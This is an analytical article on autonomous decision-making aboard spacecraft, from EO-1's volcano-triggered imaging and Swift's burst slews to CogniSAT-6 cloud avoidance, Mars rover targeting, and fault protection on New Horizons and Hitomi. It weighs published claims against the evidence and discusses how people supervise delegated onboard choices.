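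The loss of the Stromboli image is a real case of the choice in the worked example. The software dropped the observation without asking the people who had requested it. Davies and colleagues do not report whether anybody missed the image, or what other repairs CASPER could have made.

Davies and colleagues explain that the team picked Erebus for the test because its lava lake was a steady source of heat. Scientists who later examined the data confirmed that the heat was real. Erebus was therefore a good test of whether the whole loop worked, from detection to second image, but not of whether ASE could find something unexpected. Press accounts made the event sound more dramatic. SpaceDaily's *NASA Spacecraft Detects Volcanic Activity In Antarctica* (2004) reported that the software had "discovered a new eruption on Erebus", but the account by Davies and colleagues gives no sign of one.

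NASA's announcement was more careful but could be misunderstood in a similar way. JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano* contrasts the rapid news from Erebus with the months it could typically take to learn that a remote volcano was active. That may be true of an unwatched volcano, but everyone involved already knew that Erebus was active. In the same release, which SpaceNews carried in full, Steve Chien of JPL called ASE the first use of autonomy that let a spacecraft make decisions without waiting for commands from scientists. That claim is too broad, because Remote Agent had planned activities on Deep Space One five years earlier. ASE added the ability to change the plan based on the satellite's own scientific data.

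Only the flight software, not the planner, worked at anything close to split-second speed, although a video caption on the website Cosmos Observatory attributes "split-second decisions" to spacecraft equipped with ASE.

### From experiment to normal operations

By April 2005, ASE had taken more than 1,500 science images and run for as long as three weeks without a break, and the operations team was using it for everyday work. But that January, an error in a new version had crashed the planner, and EO-1 went back to its normal control system while engineers looked for the cause.

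*Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, a NASA poster by the teams that built the software, gives totals of over 67,000 images and about 3 million commands from 2004 until NASA ended the mission in 2017. That is roughly 100 images a week and 45 commands per image. The planning system controlled everything the satellite did except the manoeuvres that adjusted its orbit.

These totals are good evidence that the software could run a satellite for years, but most of the goals came from the ground, so ASE did not choose 67,000 subjects for itself. A better measure of the full loop is the number of times ASE analysed an image on board and then triggered another observation. According to Sherwood and colleagues, it had done so more than 1,500 times by 2007, while taking over 11,000 images since the end of the formal tests. That is about one follow-up for every seven images, and hundreds of changes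 a year to the satellite's plan in response to what it had just photographed.

### Science return

Sherwood and colleagues report that EO-1's science return, measured in science events captured per megabyte of data sent to the ground, increased by a factor of more than 100. The figure appears only in the summary at the start of their paper, without a calculation or a stated comparison period, so readers cannot check it from the paper.

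A hundredfold increase in events returned per megabyte does not mean that EO-1 observed 100 times as many eruptions. Suppose a satellite takes 100 images and one shows an eruption. Sending down only that image, instead of all 100, reports the same eruption with a hundredth of the data, so the return per megabyte is 100 times as high. Sending only a summary of the hot area, which could shrink more than 500 megabytes to about 20 kilobytes, raises the figure further.

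The measure is reasonable when the radio link is the bottleneck, as it is on many deep-space missions. But it credits the software for every discarded image, including those a scientist might have found useful for another purpose.

The ASE teams report that EO-1 took 33% more scenes after they improved how the ground planner, ASPEN, predicted the temperature of the Hyperion instrument. ASPEN shared its core planning software with CASPER, the onboard planner. Because the comparison is between a better and a worse thermal model, the gain shows the value of accurate planning, whether on the satellite or on the ground, but not what onboard decisions added.

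### Operating cost

The cost figures have a clearer basis. EO-1's flight operations team estimated the annual cost of planning the mission with and without ASE by adding up the work for each function, such as flight dynamics and command generation.

| Annual cost | Without ASE | With ASE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and command sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Observation planning | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
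| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

Both estimates are for the same service, about 100 observations a week and the ability to switch to an urgent target within 24 hours. The team based the cost without ASE on actual earlier spending where it could, and the cost with ASE on experience up to September 2005. EO-1 then stayed within the lower budget from October 2005 to February 2006, while meeting or exceeding its requirements for scientific data. This checks the lower estimate against real spending, though only over four months.

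The saving of about 53% came from the whole system, including the software on the ground. On the ground, ASPEN took over selecting images and scheduling transmissions. The system also uploaded new goal files automatically, so the mission needed fewer operators at weekends. The mission could have automated much of this without a planner on the satellite, and Sherwood and colleagues do not separate the savings from ground automation from those due to the onboard software.

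The table also leaves out the cost of developing ASE. The project spent several hundred thousand dollars on three test systems alone. Savings of a million dollars a year would quickly cover the development cost on a mission that lasted until 2017, but might never cover it on a mission of a few months. In favour of the estimate, Chien and colleagues say that EO-1's operators had already made most of the easy improvements before ASE flew, so the savings probably did not come from fixing an unusually wasteful operation.

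The new system also gave scientists more flexibility. Before ASE, they normally chose targets 6 to 12 days ahead. They could change a target 1 to 3 days ahead, but each change took so much manual work that the team made few. With ASE, requests two days ahead became common.

### Alerts from other satellites and from the ground

EO-1 could detect an eruption only in the narrow strip it was photographing. Some other instruments, such as MODIS on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, covered much more ground in less detail. MODIS passes over every place on Earth about four times a day, but the smallest features it can distinguish are 250 metres to a kilometre across. The ASE team connected EO-1 to MODIS and many other sources in a network called a sensorweb, so that EO-1 could take a detailed image after another source made a coarse detection.

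Programs on the ground collected alerts from websites and emails, converted them to a common format and compared them with instructions from scientists. A volcanologist could require several confident alerts before requesting an image of Kilauea in Hawaii, which is active much of the time. For a quieter volcano such as Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion, one doubtful alert might be enough. Setting a different threshold for each place dealt with the problem of rare events. ASPEN then fitted the request into the schedule, and controllers' software sent it to the satellite.

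CASPER made the final decision on whether the new image would fit. It had more recent information about the satellite's resources than ASPEN and might already have added observations itself, so it could reject a request that had looked feasible on the ground.

Some alerts came from instruments on the ground. On Kilauea, the sensorweb used gas sensors, seismic instruments and tiltmeters, which measure the swelling of the ground. Together they could point to an eruption before any lava appeared, when a satellite looking for heat would have found nothing. In Wisconsin, temperature readings from lakes prompted EO-1 to image them as they froze and thawed.

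No person had to approve each request, but much of the decision-making took place on the ground. Under the definition used for onboard autonomy, EO-1 was the instrument in these cases, not the detector. The sensorweb also depended on every radio link in the chain. Data from the MODIS fire-mapping system became available three to six hours after the satellite collected it, while a system based on weather satellites could send a volcano alert within an hour. In either case, EO-1 still had to receive the request and pass over the site.

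By the end of the mission, the sensorweb had processed over 100,000 alerts and obtained thousands of scenes with no human intervention. More than 35% of the volcano scenes it triggered showed active heat. The teams report that the rate for MODIS, which observes continuously, is more than 100 times lower. The alerts did far better than looking everywhere, but that is an easy standard to beat because most of the Earth has no volcanoes. A more useful comparison would be with EO-1 images of known volcanoes taken on a fixed schedule, which the poster does not include. Clouds, false alerts and eruptions that had died down before EO-1 arrived could all have contributed to the nearly two thirds of triggered volcano scenes that showed no active heat.

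The sensorweb also tracked floods in Thailand, using MODIS alerts to direct EO-1 and commercial satellites to flooded areas. The teams report that this doubled how often they obtained detailed images, though the gain cannot be credited to EO-1 alone.

On 21 January 2017, a fissure opened at the top of Erta Ale, an Ethiopian volcano with a lava lake, in one of the last eruptions that ASE recorded. Volcanologists asked for images from EO-1, but according to SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake*, another satellite's detection had already led the software to order them. The images were processed and on the ground by the time the scientists needed them.

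## Acting when no reply from the ground could arrive in time

EO-1's planner could be slow because the next chance to photograph a volcano was usually hours or days away. Some spacecraft have about a minute to act. A telescope must turn towards an exploding star before the light fades, and a satellite looking for a gap in the clouds must find one before passing it. A Mars rover also chooses rocks for its laser without waiting for instructions from the ground, although this choice is less urgent because the rocks will still be there the next day.

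The rover's operators had a different reason for giving up the decision. Asking first works only if

time to send the news + time to decide + time to send the reply ≤ time left to act

No reply could reach the telescope in time, so people can either let the software act or lose the observation. A reply could reach the rover in time, but the rover would waste much of a day waiting for it.

Distance causes only part of the delay in a reply from the ground. Even with a permanent link to a satellite in low orbit, someone would have to look at the data and decide what to do.

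The reason for letting software decide onboard affects how people can supervise it. The rover's operators can take the decision back whenever they accept slower progress. The telescope's operators cannot approve each turn, so they have to set the limits and priorities beforehand and correct them afterwards.

### Turning towards a gamma-ray burst

NASA launched the Swift observatory into low Earth orbit in November 2004 to study gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of high-energy radiation from distant collapsing or colliding stars. A burst can appear anywhere in the sky and lasts from a fraction of a second to several minutes. It leaves an afterglow in X-rays and visible light that fades over hours or days. *The Swift Gamma-Ray Burst Mission* (Gehrels, Chincarini and colleagues, 2004) describes how the observatory should respond.

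Swift's Burst Alert Telescope watches about a ninth of the sky. When its count of gamma rays jumps, software works out whether they come from a single new point and where that point is. This takes roughly 12 seconds and gives a position accurate to a few arcminutes, about a tenth of the width of the full Moon. Swift's other two telescopes, one for X-rays and one for ultraviolet and visible light, see only a small patch of sky, so the whole spacecraft has to turn to point them at the burst.

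Every planned observation has a merit value, and Swift's software assigns one to the burst too. If the burst's value is higher than that of the observation in progress, the software requests a turn, or slew. The attitude control software then checks the request against the pointing limits, which keep the telescopes about 45 degrees or more from the Sun and away from the Moon and the bright edge of the Earth. If the new direction is allowed, the spacecraft turns, which takes 20 to 75 seconds depending on the angle.

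Many bursts are over by then, so what Swift gains is mostly an early view of the afterglow. Suppose an afterglow fades in inverse proportion to time:

brightness ∝ 1 / time since the burst

If the afterglow of a gamma-ray burst fades in inverse proportion to time, a telescope that starts observing after 90 seconds sees it 40 times as bright as one that starts after an hour. Real afterglows are less regular, and some drop steeply and then level off for a while, but observations in the early minutes still provide information that later ones cannot.

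Swift is an unusual case of acting before the ground knows, because the ground learns of a burst almost at once. The observatory sends the burst's position down through relay satellites, and an automated network passes it to astronomers within tens of seconds. Some of them may read the alert while Swift is still turning, but none could weigh the burst against the current observation and get a command to the spacecraft in that time. Better communications would shorten only part of the delay, because people would still need time to decide.

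People delegated to Swift the choice of whether to interrupt its current observation for a given burst, but they still set the merit scale, the pointing limits and the program of observations that follows the turn. A false alarm therefore takes some observing time away from a target that Swift can usually revisit. If a planned observation cannot be repeated, operators can protect it by giving it a high enough merit value.

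### Ninety seconds on CogniSAT-6

Most Earth-imaging satellites photograph whatever is directly below them, and clouds can block the view up to two thirds of the time, according to NASA JPL. The EO-1 satellite could reject a cloudy image only after taking it. With Dynamic Targeting, a technique from JPL, a satellite looks ahead and uses what it finds to aim its camera during the same overflight.

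JPL tested it in 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a satellite about the size of a briefcase, in orbit 500 kilometres up. The company Open Cosmos built and operates the satellite, and the Irish company Ubotica supplied the computing payload, which uses a commercial image-processing chip. CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so it has to tilt forward to look ahead and then tilt back. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, give the time available for three angles:

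| Forward tilt | Time until the satellite is overhead |
|---|---|
| 40 degrees | 60 seconds |
| 45 degrees | 74 seconds |
| 50 degrees | 90 seconds |

A larger tilt buys time but gives a more distorted picture, and leaves the clouds longer to move.

The turn back takes up most of the available time. In a test over the Democratic Republic of Congo on 1 August 2025, the satellite took 60 to 70 seconds to reach its new direction, and then a little longer to settle. If it had waited for the analysis to finish before turning, it could easily have been late. But the satellite has to tilt back whatever the analysis finds, and only the sideways roll depends on the result, so the engineers could let the turn begin while the computer was still working.

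Ubotica's own approximate timings, in *From Passive Observation to Live Earth Intelligence*, fit this account. They put the first image 90 seconds before the overflight, the analysis 60 seconds before it and the decision 45 seconds before it. To finish by the overflight, a turn lasting 60 to 70 seconds would have to begin before the analysis.

Much of the time between taking the first image and analysing it is spent on readout, which moves the image from the camera to the processor. Readout can normally take minutes without causing harm, because the image has to wait for a ground contact anyway. Before the tests, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* that only some of the pixels or spectral bands be read out. They also replaced careful correction for the atmosphere with a simple contrast stretch. As with EO-1's detectors, the software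 had to work with a rougher image than scientists would use on the ground.

### Choosing a strip

The software had six seconds to analyze the picture. A neural network first marked each pixel as cloud or clear. The software then averaged the marks along the direction of flight, which reduced the picture to a row of numbers, each giving the share of cloud in one narrow column. Finally, it slid a window of fixed width along the row to find the position with the least total cloud.

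Suppose the row has eight columns and the window covers three of them:

cloud share: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9

The six possible totals are 2.3, 1.6, 0.9, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.9. The lowest is 0.6, for the fourth, fifth and sixth columns, so the satellite should photograph that strip. On average, 20% of it is under cloud.

Finally, the software looks up the strip in a table that gives the roll angle for each position. Engineers calculate the table on the ground for each overflight.

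The only choice people left to the software was which angle to pick from a list. They had already chosen the place, the time, the forward tilt, the width of the window and what counted as cloud. EO-1's planner could produce plans that nobody had seen before, but the engineers here could inspect every angle in the table before sending the table up. The software could not invent a new manoeuvre, but it could choose a poor angle, for example because the network mistook snow for cloud, and the satellite would then return a poor picture.

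Averaging loses information about how cloud is distributed within a column. A column with solid cloud over its northern half and clear sky over the rest gets the same score, 0.5, as a column with small clouds scattered all along it. A scientist who wanted one unbroken clear area would much prefer the first. But the average is quick to compute and is a sensible measure for the general aim of photographing less cloud.

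NASA JPL's announcement of the first test says the satellite cancels the image if the scene ahead is cloudy, to save storage for another target. The algorithm that Chien and colleagues describe instead always picks an angle, since some window has the lowest total even when every column is overcast. For anyone relying on the images, picking an angle risks a worse view than another angle would have given, and the ability to cancel adds the risk of getting no image. Cancelling is part of the general idea of Dynamic Targeting, but the published steps for CogniSAT-6 do not include it.

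### Problems in flight

The ground does not stay put during the 90 seconds. At the equator, the Earth's surface moves east at about 465 metres a second, so

465 × 90 = 41,850 metres

If the satellite flew due south and tilted straight back, it would look down on ground nearly 42 kilometres from the track it had analysed. That is a sideways error of almost five degrees from an altitude of 500 kilometres. The engineers knew the satellite's path and the latitude of each site, so they included the correction in the table of roll angles. They could instead have aimed the first image to one side, but that would have distorted it further.

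The second problem turned up in the early tests. The camera reads its spectral bands one after another, and nobody had planned for it to do this while looking 50 degrees ahead. At that angle the bands didn't line up, so a detector that compared the red and infrared brightness of one pixel was comparing two different patches of ground. The team switched to a detector that used only the panchromatic band, a single broad measurement of brightness, and found that it worked well enough. They also modeled the misalignment so that the camera could adjust its settings to compensate, and were still testing this when they reported on the flights.

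Neither problem involved the decision itself. Even if it ranked the strips perfectly, the satellite would still photograph the wrong place or classify a scrambled image. A team that tested the neural network alone, with well-aligned pictures, would have missed both faults.

### What the flights established

In 2024, JPL's software analysed images on CogniSAT-6 but did not redirect the satellite, and it took ten minutes per image, according to an article in Aerospace America published before the 2025 tests. The goal at the time was for it to find a target and redirect the camera within 50 seconds. The first full test, in mid-July 2025, took less than 90 seconds with no human involvement, according to NASA JPL. By 29 August the team had flown eight tests, including one over Brazil on 17 July, and more followed in September.

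These flights are good evidence that a small satellite with one camera can complete the whole loop in time, but much weaker evidence of how many clouds it avoids. Measuring that would require comparing the strip the software chose on each pass with the strip straight below, which the satellite would otherwise have photographed. Chien and colleagues give no such comparison. The data for one may exist, because the article in Aerospace America describes a plan to save all the images, both ahead and overhead, so that scientists could evaluate the software. Saving them is a useful precaution during a trial, and it avoids the trouble with satellites that delete whatever they reject.

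Before the CogniSAT-6 tests, Steve Chien of JPL told Aerospace America that one satellite, Japan's GOSAT-2, was already publicly known to look ahead, judge what was worth imaging and retarget itself with no human involved. Ubotica's claim, on its *Missions* page, that CogniSAT-6 was the first Earth-observing satellite to do this is therefore too broad. NASA JPL claims only that it was the first to do so with AI on board.

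Cloud avoidance is a less clear example of either reason for not asking the ground than a gamma-ray burst is. The satellite would fly past before a reply could arrive, so it would lose the chance to take one picture, but the ground beneath the clouds will still be there on the next pass. For a wildfire or a storm, the next pass may be too late. NASA JPL planned tests of both kinds of target after the first flight, with a different detector for each.

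The most demanding proposal is for a radar satellite that looks for deep convective ice storms, which are rare and brief. A forward-looking instrument would detect the storm, and the radar would then keep it in view for six to eight minutes as the satellite passed. The satellite would decide what to study as well as where to point, so people would be handing over a larger choice. False alarms would also be more serious than they are with clouds, since each would occupy the radar for minutes. But the radar's own measurements should quickly show that there was no storm, so the software could be designed to stop early.

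JPL also plans to use one satellite's detections to direct another, in a project called Federated Autonomous Measurement. In July 2025, JPL expected tests to begin that year, but Ubotica has since announced a start in summer 2026, with six spacecraft. A satellite following a few minutes behind the first would have more time to turn, and would not need to tilt forward and back within a single overflight.

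### GOSAT-2 in routine use

GOSAT-2 measures carbon dioxide and methane from orbit by splitting sunlight reflected from the Earth into its wavelengths. Clouds spoil the measurement, because light that bounces off a cloud has not passed through the air beneath it. A camera on the satellite checks for clouds ahead, and the software then aims the instrument at a clear spot nearby.

JAXA, the Japanese space agency, uses this in normal operations, which makes it a stronger precedent than a series of test flights. The task is also easier than CogniSAT-6's, because JAXA's satellite has a separate camera for looking and does not have to tilt forward first. Chien and colleagues say that it works "quite effectively" and yields more usable data, but they give no figure.

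The software chooses where to point within reach of a planned measurement, a small decision that it repeats all day. People could hardly make these decisions even with a perfect radio link, since they would have to study a stream of cloud pictures and respond to each within moments. They would also gain little by trying, because a wrong decision loses one measurement among a great many. Scientists do have to watch for bias, however. If the software always points the instrument at clear air, the measurements come disproportionately from places and times with few clouds, and their average may not represent the region as a whole. Clouds cause some of this bias even without the software, because scientists have to discard cloudy measurements anyway.

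### Choosing rocks on Mars

The ChemCam instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover fires a laser at a rock up to about seven metres away and identifies chemical elements from the light given off by the hot vapour this produces. The laser has to hit a very small spot. After a drive, the rover is among rocks that nobody on Earth has seen, so scientists need its pictures before they can tell it where to aim, and the commands they then prepare are usually for the following day.

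The software AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) picks targets for the Mars Science Laboratory rover's ChemCam instrument without waiting for the ground. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) describes its first year or so of routine use. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera, and AEGIS looks for edges that form a closed outline, which probably marks a rock or a patch of bedrock. It measures properties of each outline, such as size, shape and brightness, and ranks the candidates by how well they match a description supplied by scientists. It then points ChemCam at the best match and takes the measurement. Finding and ranking targets takes tens to hundreds of seconds on the rover's slow computer.

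In this mode, people hand over the choice of rock but keep the choice of what kind of rock to look for. If they ask for pale bedrock, AEGIS will not decide that a dark pebble would be more interesting. A second mode hands over even less. The scientists choose the feature themselves, and AEGIS only corrects the aim, by a few thousandths of a radian. At a distance of three metres, an error of three thousandths is

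3 metres × 0.003 = 9 millimetres

which is enough to miss a narrow mineral vein.

Francis and colleagues tested the first mode over 2.5 kilometres of driving into new terrain. AEGIS selected the kind of material the scientists most wanted in more than 93% of cases, compared with an expected rate of about 24% for blind pointing, in which the rover aims in a direction fixed beforehand.

The 24% is an estimate of what would have happened without AEGIS, not the result of a parallel trial, but the gap between 24% and 93% is so large that a moderate error in the estimate would not change the conclusion. The choice of comparison matters more. Blind pointing is the right comparison if the rover will drive away the next morning, because the scientists' only other option is to collect nothing. If the rover could stay a day, the right comparison is a scientist who has seen the pictures, who would probably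 do better than 93%. The 93% also measures whether AEGIS found what scientists asked for, which is easier to score than whether they learned anything from the rock.

The rover could wait for the ground, but waiting would delay its drive. Even at the greatest distance, a radio signal needs only about 45 minutes to go to Mars and back. Most of the delay comes from the wait for a communications pass and from the daily planning cycle. The deadline comes from the team's own wish to keep driving, so they can extend it. When AEGIS picks a dull rock and the pictures show a better one beside it, the scientists can delay the drive and measure that one as well. Swift's operators cannot extend their deadline, because they have no control over how long a burst lasts.

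AEGIS has been in routine use since May 2016, and NASA's newer rover, Perseverance, carries a version for its own laser. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*, still cites the 93% figure as an example of current practice, but without the 24% needed to interpret it. Brown argues that such software solves one physical problem, limited bandwidth, and does not amount to machine judgment. "Narrow" is a fair description of a program that ranks outlines against a list of preferred features. The bandwidth explanation is less convincing, because a faster radio link would deliver more pictures from Mars but would not shorten the signal delay or the wait while scientists are asleep.

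### A second look at a ship

Ubotica wants to sell a service that finds ships from orbit. On 4 November 2026 it announced a test in which, by the company's account, AI on an operational satellite in low Earth orbit detected a vessel in the Pacific Ocean, and the satellite then scheduled and carried out an observation on its own (NewsBreak, *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*, 2026).

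Ubotica is describing its own product here, and it had good reason to present the test favourably. It had raised $11 million that June to bring its maritime service to governments and agencies, according to Evertiq's *Ubotica raises $11M to scale real-time maritime intelligence* (2026). The claim is plausible, though. EO-1 had been scheduling its own follow-up images since 2004 with far less computing power, and Ubotica had listed autonomous scheduling in *One Year of CogniSAT-6* among the features it would try next.

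This choice is wider than the one in Dynamic Targeting, where the software only aimed a picture that the satellite was going to take anyway. Here the software decides to make another observation and finds a time for it, which may mean dropping something else, as when EO-1 dropped an image of Stromboli.

Could the satellite have asked first? Ships move, but slowly by a satellite's standards. At 15 knots, a ship covers about 28 kilometres an hour. Ubotica's own figures for CogniSAT-6 make it possible to work out roughly what asking would cost. It claims that the satellite can process a scene of 800 square kilometres in around 90 seconds and get a 200-byte message about the ships in it to the ground in under ten minutes. Allow ten minutes for the message, five for an operator to decide and ten for the reply:

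28 × 25 / 60 ≈ 12 kilometres

A scene of 800 square kilometres, if square, is about 28 kilometres across. A second image centred on the ship's old position would still just include the ship, 12 kilometres from the centre. The satellite also estimates the ship's heading, so it could aim ahead.

On these figures, an operator could often approve a second image that was due at least half an hour later. No reply would arrive in time if the satellite had to turn back for the second image during the same overflight, which lasts only minutes. Which of the two reasons applies to the ship therefore depends on when the second image is due. An operator who wanted to keep control could decide on the later images and delegate only the immediate ones.

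Waiting longer makes the search harder. After 90 minutes, roughly one orbit, a ship at 15 knots could be anywhere within 42 kilometres of where it was. That area is about 5,500 square kilometres, or seven such scenes. The same satellite will also rarely be over the right place on its next orbit, because the Earth has turned beneath it. This is probably the best argument for letting several satellites pass detections to one another, as Federated Autonomous Measurement is meant to do.

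Ubotica reports a detection rate of over 90% but gives no false alarm rate alongside it. If the software mistakes a wave or an oil platform for a ship, the satellite wastes an image. But the customers are governments looking for threats at sea, and a mistake in a report to them could lead a patrol boat to stop the wrong crew.

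## Safe mode and other automatic fallbacks

If a satellite's power runs low or its main computer stops, the mission may be over before anyone on the ground learns of the fault. Engineers therefore build in fault protection, which automatically detects dangerous conditions on board and runs a predetermined response. On EO-1, fault protection was the lowest of several checks on what ASE could command.

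### From a bad reading to safe mode

Fault protection usually tries a small remedy before a drastic one. The example below uses invented numbers for a fuel line that must not freeze.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Monitored value | Software reads the temperature of the line once a second |
| Threshold | Any reading below 5 °C counts as bad |
| Persistence count | The software acts only after 60 bad readings in a row |
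| Local response | It switches on a spare heater |
| Safe mode | If the line is still too cold after 20 minutes, the spacecraft stops its other work and waits for operators |

The persistence count guards against noise. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is wrong and the errors fall at random. With one reading a second, a rule that acted on a single bad reading would raise about 86 false alarms a day. A rule that needed three in a row would raise one in about 32 years:

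86,400 × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 0.00009 false alarms a day

This delays the response by two seconds, which hardly matters for a cold pipe but might for a short circuit. Real errors also tend to occur close together, for example while a spacecraft is turning, so designers set a different count for each rule.

*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007) describes a full set of fault-response rules, 126 at launch, on the NASA probe that flew past Pluto. A rule can run commands to correct the fault, send a radio tone to alert operators, or put the probe into one of two safe states, pointing at either the Earth or the Sun.

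Some rules calculate a value before checking it. To look for a fuel leak, the software works out the volume of the gas that pushes fuel out of the tank:

gas volume ∝ temperature / pressure

If temperature and pressure both fall by 5%, the gas volume is unchanged and the tank has only cooled. If only the pressure falls by 5%, the gas has expanded by about 5%, so fuel must have left the tank. The pressure drop is the same in both cases, so checking pressure against a simple limit would not show whether fuel had been lost.

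A program cannot report that the computer running it has stopped, so on New Horizons, circuits in the power distribution unit monitor the main computer's activity, known as its heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops, the circuits switch control to a spare computer.

### What safe mode keeps running

Safe mode keeps a spacecraft powered, at a tolerable temperature and in radio contact. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as powering off everything that does not serve safety or communication. In safe mode, New Horizons suspends its planned activities and keeps its antenna pointed towards the Earth, according to NASA's *New Horizons Exits Brief Safe Mode, Recovery Operations Continue*. It spins to stay pointed that way. It also keeps its thrusters warm, so safe mode uses as much power as a course correction.

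To bring a spacecraft out of safe mode, operators find its signal, read the telemetry, work out the cause and decide which equipment they can trust. Then they write recovery commands, test them on a simulator and send them in stages, checking the result of each stage before going on. They restart the observations last. After its Pluto flyby, New Horizons once spent just over 24 hours in safe mode following an error in loading commands.

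### Stopping or carrying on

A system fails safe if it responds to a fault by stopping in a harmless state. It fails operational if it keeps doing the critical task, perhaps less accurately or with spare equipment. Stopping is usually the better choice for a spacecraft in a stable orbit, because it will stay in orbit without doing anything and its work can wait.

A lander on its way down has no harmless state to stop in. Gravity on Mars is 3.7 metres a second squared, so a lander that shut off its engine while hovering a kilometre up would hit the ground in

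√(2 × 1,000 / 3.7) ≈ 23 seconds

The signal announcing the fault would take at least three minutes to reach Earth. Orbit insertion, in which a spacecraft fires its engine near a planet so that gravity can capture it, has a similar deadline. If safe mode cuts the burn short, the spacecraft may fly past the planet, and a burn some hours later may need more fuel than the spacecraft has left. A spacecraft that enters safe mode during a flyby may be unharmed, but it passes its target while waiting for instructions.

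Waiting can also ruin a mission gradually. Touma and colleagues consider a battery-powered lander on Jupiter's moon Europa that could contact Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit. If it stopped just after losing contact, it might spend nearly two days of its short life idle before anyone knew.

Continuing after a fault is also dangerous, because a spacecraft that keeps using a faulty thruster may waste its fuel or spin out of control. Designers can limit that danger by letting the spacecraft continue only during the hours when stopping would be worse, as the New Horizons team did.

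### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

New Horizons left Earth in January 2006 and had one chance to photograph Pluto, on 14 July 2015. Bowman (2023), who was managing operations, recounts in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* that the main computer was overloaded on 4 July. Controllers were loading the command sequence for the flyby into its permanent memory while it compressed old data to make room for new pictures. The processor could not handle both tasks at once, and its heartbeat signal stopped. The spare computer took over and the probe entered safe mode.

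| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, about 9:30 am | The spare computer takes over |
| 4 July, 1:54 pm | Controllers lose the signal |
| 4 July, 3:11 pm | Controllers find the signal from the spare computer |
| 4 July, about 10:30 pm | Managers approve a recovery plan |
| 5 July, 3:40 am | Controllers send the first recovery commands |
| 6 July, 2:43 am | The probe is back on its main computer |
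| 6 July, about 9:30 am | Controllers confirm that the probe is ready for the flyby sequence |
| 7 July | The flyby sequence starts on schedule |

The first time follows from the 4 hours 25 minutes a signal took to reach Earth. Sending a command and seeing its result took almost nine hours. The team had time for four such round trips before the flyby sequence was due, so it planned the recovery in three and kept one in reserve.

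The heartbeat check could not distinguish an overloaded computer from a broken one, so swapping computers was the right response because it was safe in either case. NASA concluded that no hardware or software fault had occurred and blamed a timing flaw in the commands. People could examine the telemetry, find that the main computer was healthy, and switch back to it.

New Horizons lost 30 of the 496 observations planned between 4 July and the end of the close approach (Lakdawalla 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reporting on a press briefing). None had the highest priority. This was partly luck, but the team had also planned for a fault. Bowman explains that they expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar one. Most of the top-priority observations began three days before the spacecraft reached Pluto, so the team started the flyby sequence seven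 days before.

### Different rules for the flyby

A four-day recovery would have been too slow on 14 July, so the flyby sequence ran in a special encounter mode. If a fault interrupted the observations, the software would return the probe to the sequence instead of leaving it waiting in safe mode.

Published accounts differ slightly. Spaceflight Now's *New Horizons back in business after weekend scare* (2015) describes an automatic reset, while The Space Review's *A midsummer classic* describes a switch to the spare computer and a call for help while the commands continued. Either response would keep the probe working. Lakdawalla's notes put the interruption at about seven minutes, so the planners scheduled each top-priority observation twice, at least that far apart, and stored the two copies on different data recorders.

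The team had used the spacecraft to rehearse the central 22 hours of the flyby in 2012 and nearly all of the nine-day sequence in 2013. Just before closest approach, the probe sent back a sample of its best data from each instrument, in case it did not survive. It was then out of contact for almost 22 hours. When the signal returned, engineers for every subsystem reported that all was normal, so the probe apparently never needed the special rules during the flyby.

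Those rules offered less protection against a bad command, because both computers held the same sequence and an error in it might have stopped the spare as well. The fault on 4 July came from this kind of flaw, in commands rather than equipment. To guard against a repeat, the team relied on rehearsals, simulations and the decision to store nothing more in permanent memory during the flyby.

### Hitomi, March 2016

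JAXA launched the Hitomi X-ray observatory in February 2016 into an orbit about 575 kilometres up. It broke apart on 26 March, before regular observations began. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from telemetry up to 10:04 a.m. Japanese time that day and from simulations of what followed.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which respond quickly but have a small error that accumulates. A star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars, allowed the software to estimate this error and subtract it:

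rotation rate = gyroscope reading − estimated error

After each large turn, the software reset the estimate and let it change rapidly, to save observing time. The estimate briefly became much too large until more star tracker data corrected it. On 26 March the tracker probably locked on to the stars at about 04:10 and lost them almost immediately, leaving the estimated error at 21.7 degrees an hour. The tracker had recovered by 04:14. In those four minutes the calculated orientation had drifted by

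21.7 × 4/60 ≈ 1.4 degrees

Whenever the two measurements differed by more than one degree, the software assumed the tracker was at fault and ignored it. In this case the tracker was correct, so the software relied on the wrong measurement. The reaction wheels, which spin inside the satellite to turn it, then tried to cancel a rotation that did not exist and so set the satellite rotating.

An onboard check should have put the Hitomi satellite into a safe state as its solar panels turned away from the Sun. The check missed the problem because it used a Sun direction calculated from the software's incorrect estimate of the satellite's orientation. Hitomi had a sun sensor, but its designers left it out of the check because they feared unnecessary interruptions. The sensor measured accurately only within 20 degrees, while normal observations could point the satellite up to 30 degrees from the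 Sun-facing position.

The same error disabled another automatic response, in which electromagnets push against the Earth's magnetic field to remove excess momentum from the wheels. The electromagnets also relied on the calculated orientation, so momentum built up to 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the limit of 120.

The telemetry that ground stations received during three passes, starting at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, showed the wrong orientation, low power and odd temperatures, but no one intervened. The designers had relied on operators to notice if the software kept rejecting the star tracker, but JAXA found that nobody had communicated this task properly.

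Soon after the third pass, the wheels exceeded their limit and the software switched to its last fallback, a safe hold that uses thrusters. The safe hold was supposed to find the Sun, point the solar panels at it and wait. Hitomi was turning at only about 22 degrees an hour, so this should have been easy, but the thruster settings were wrong.

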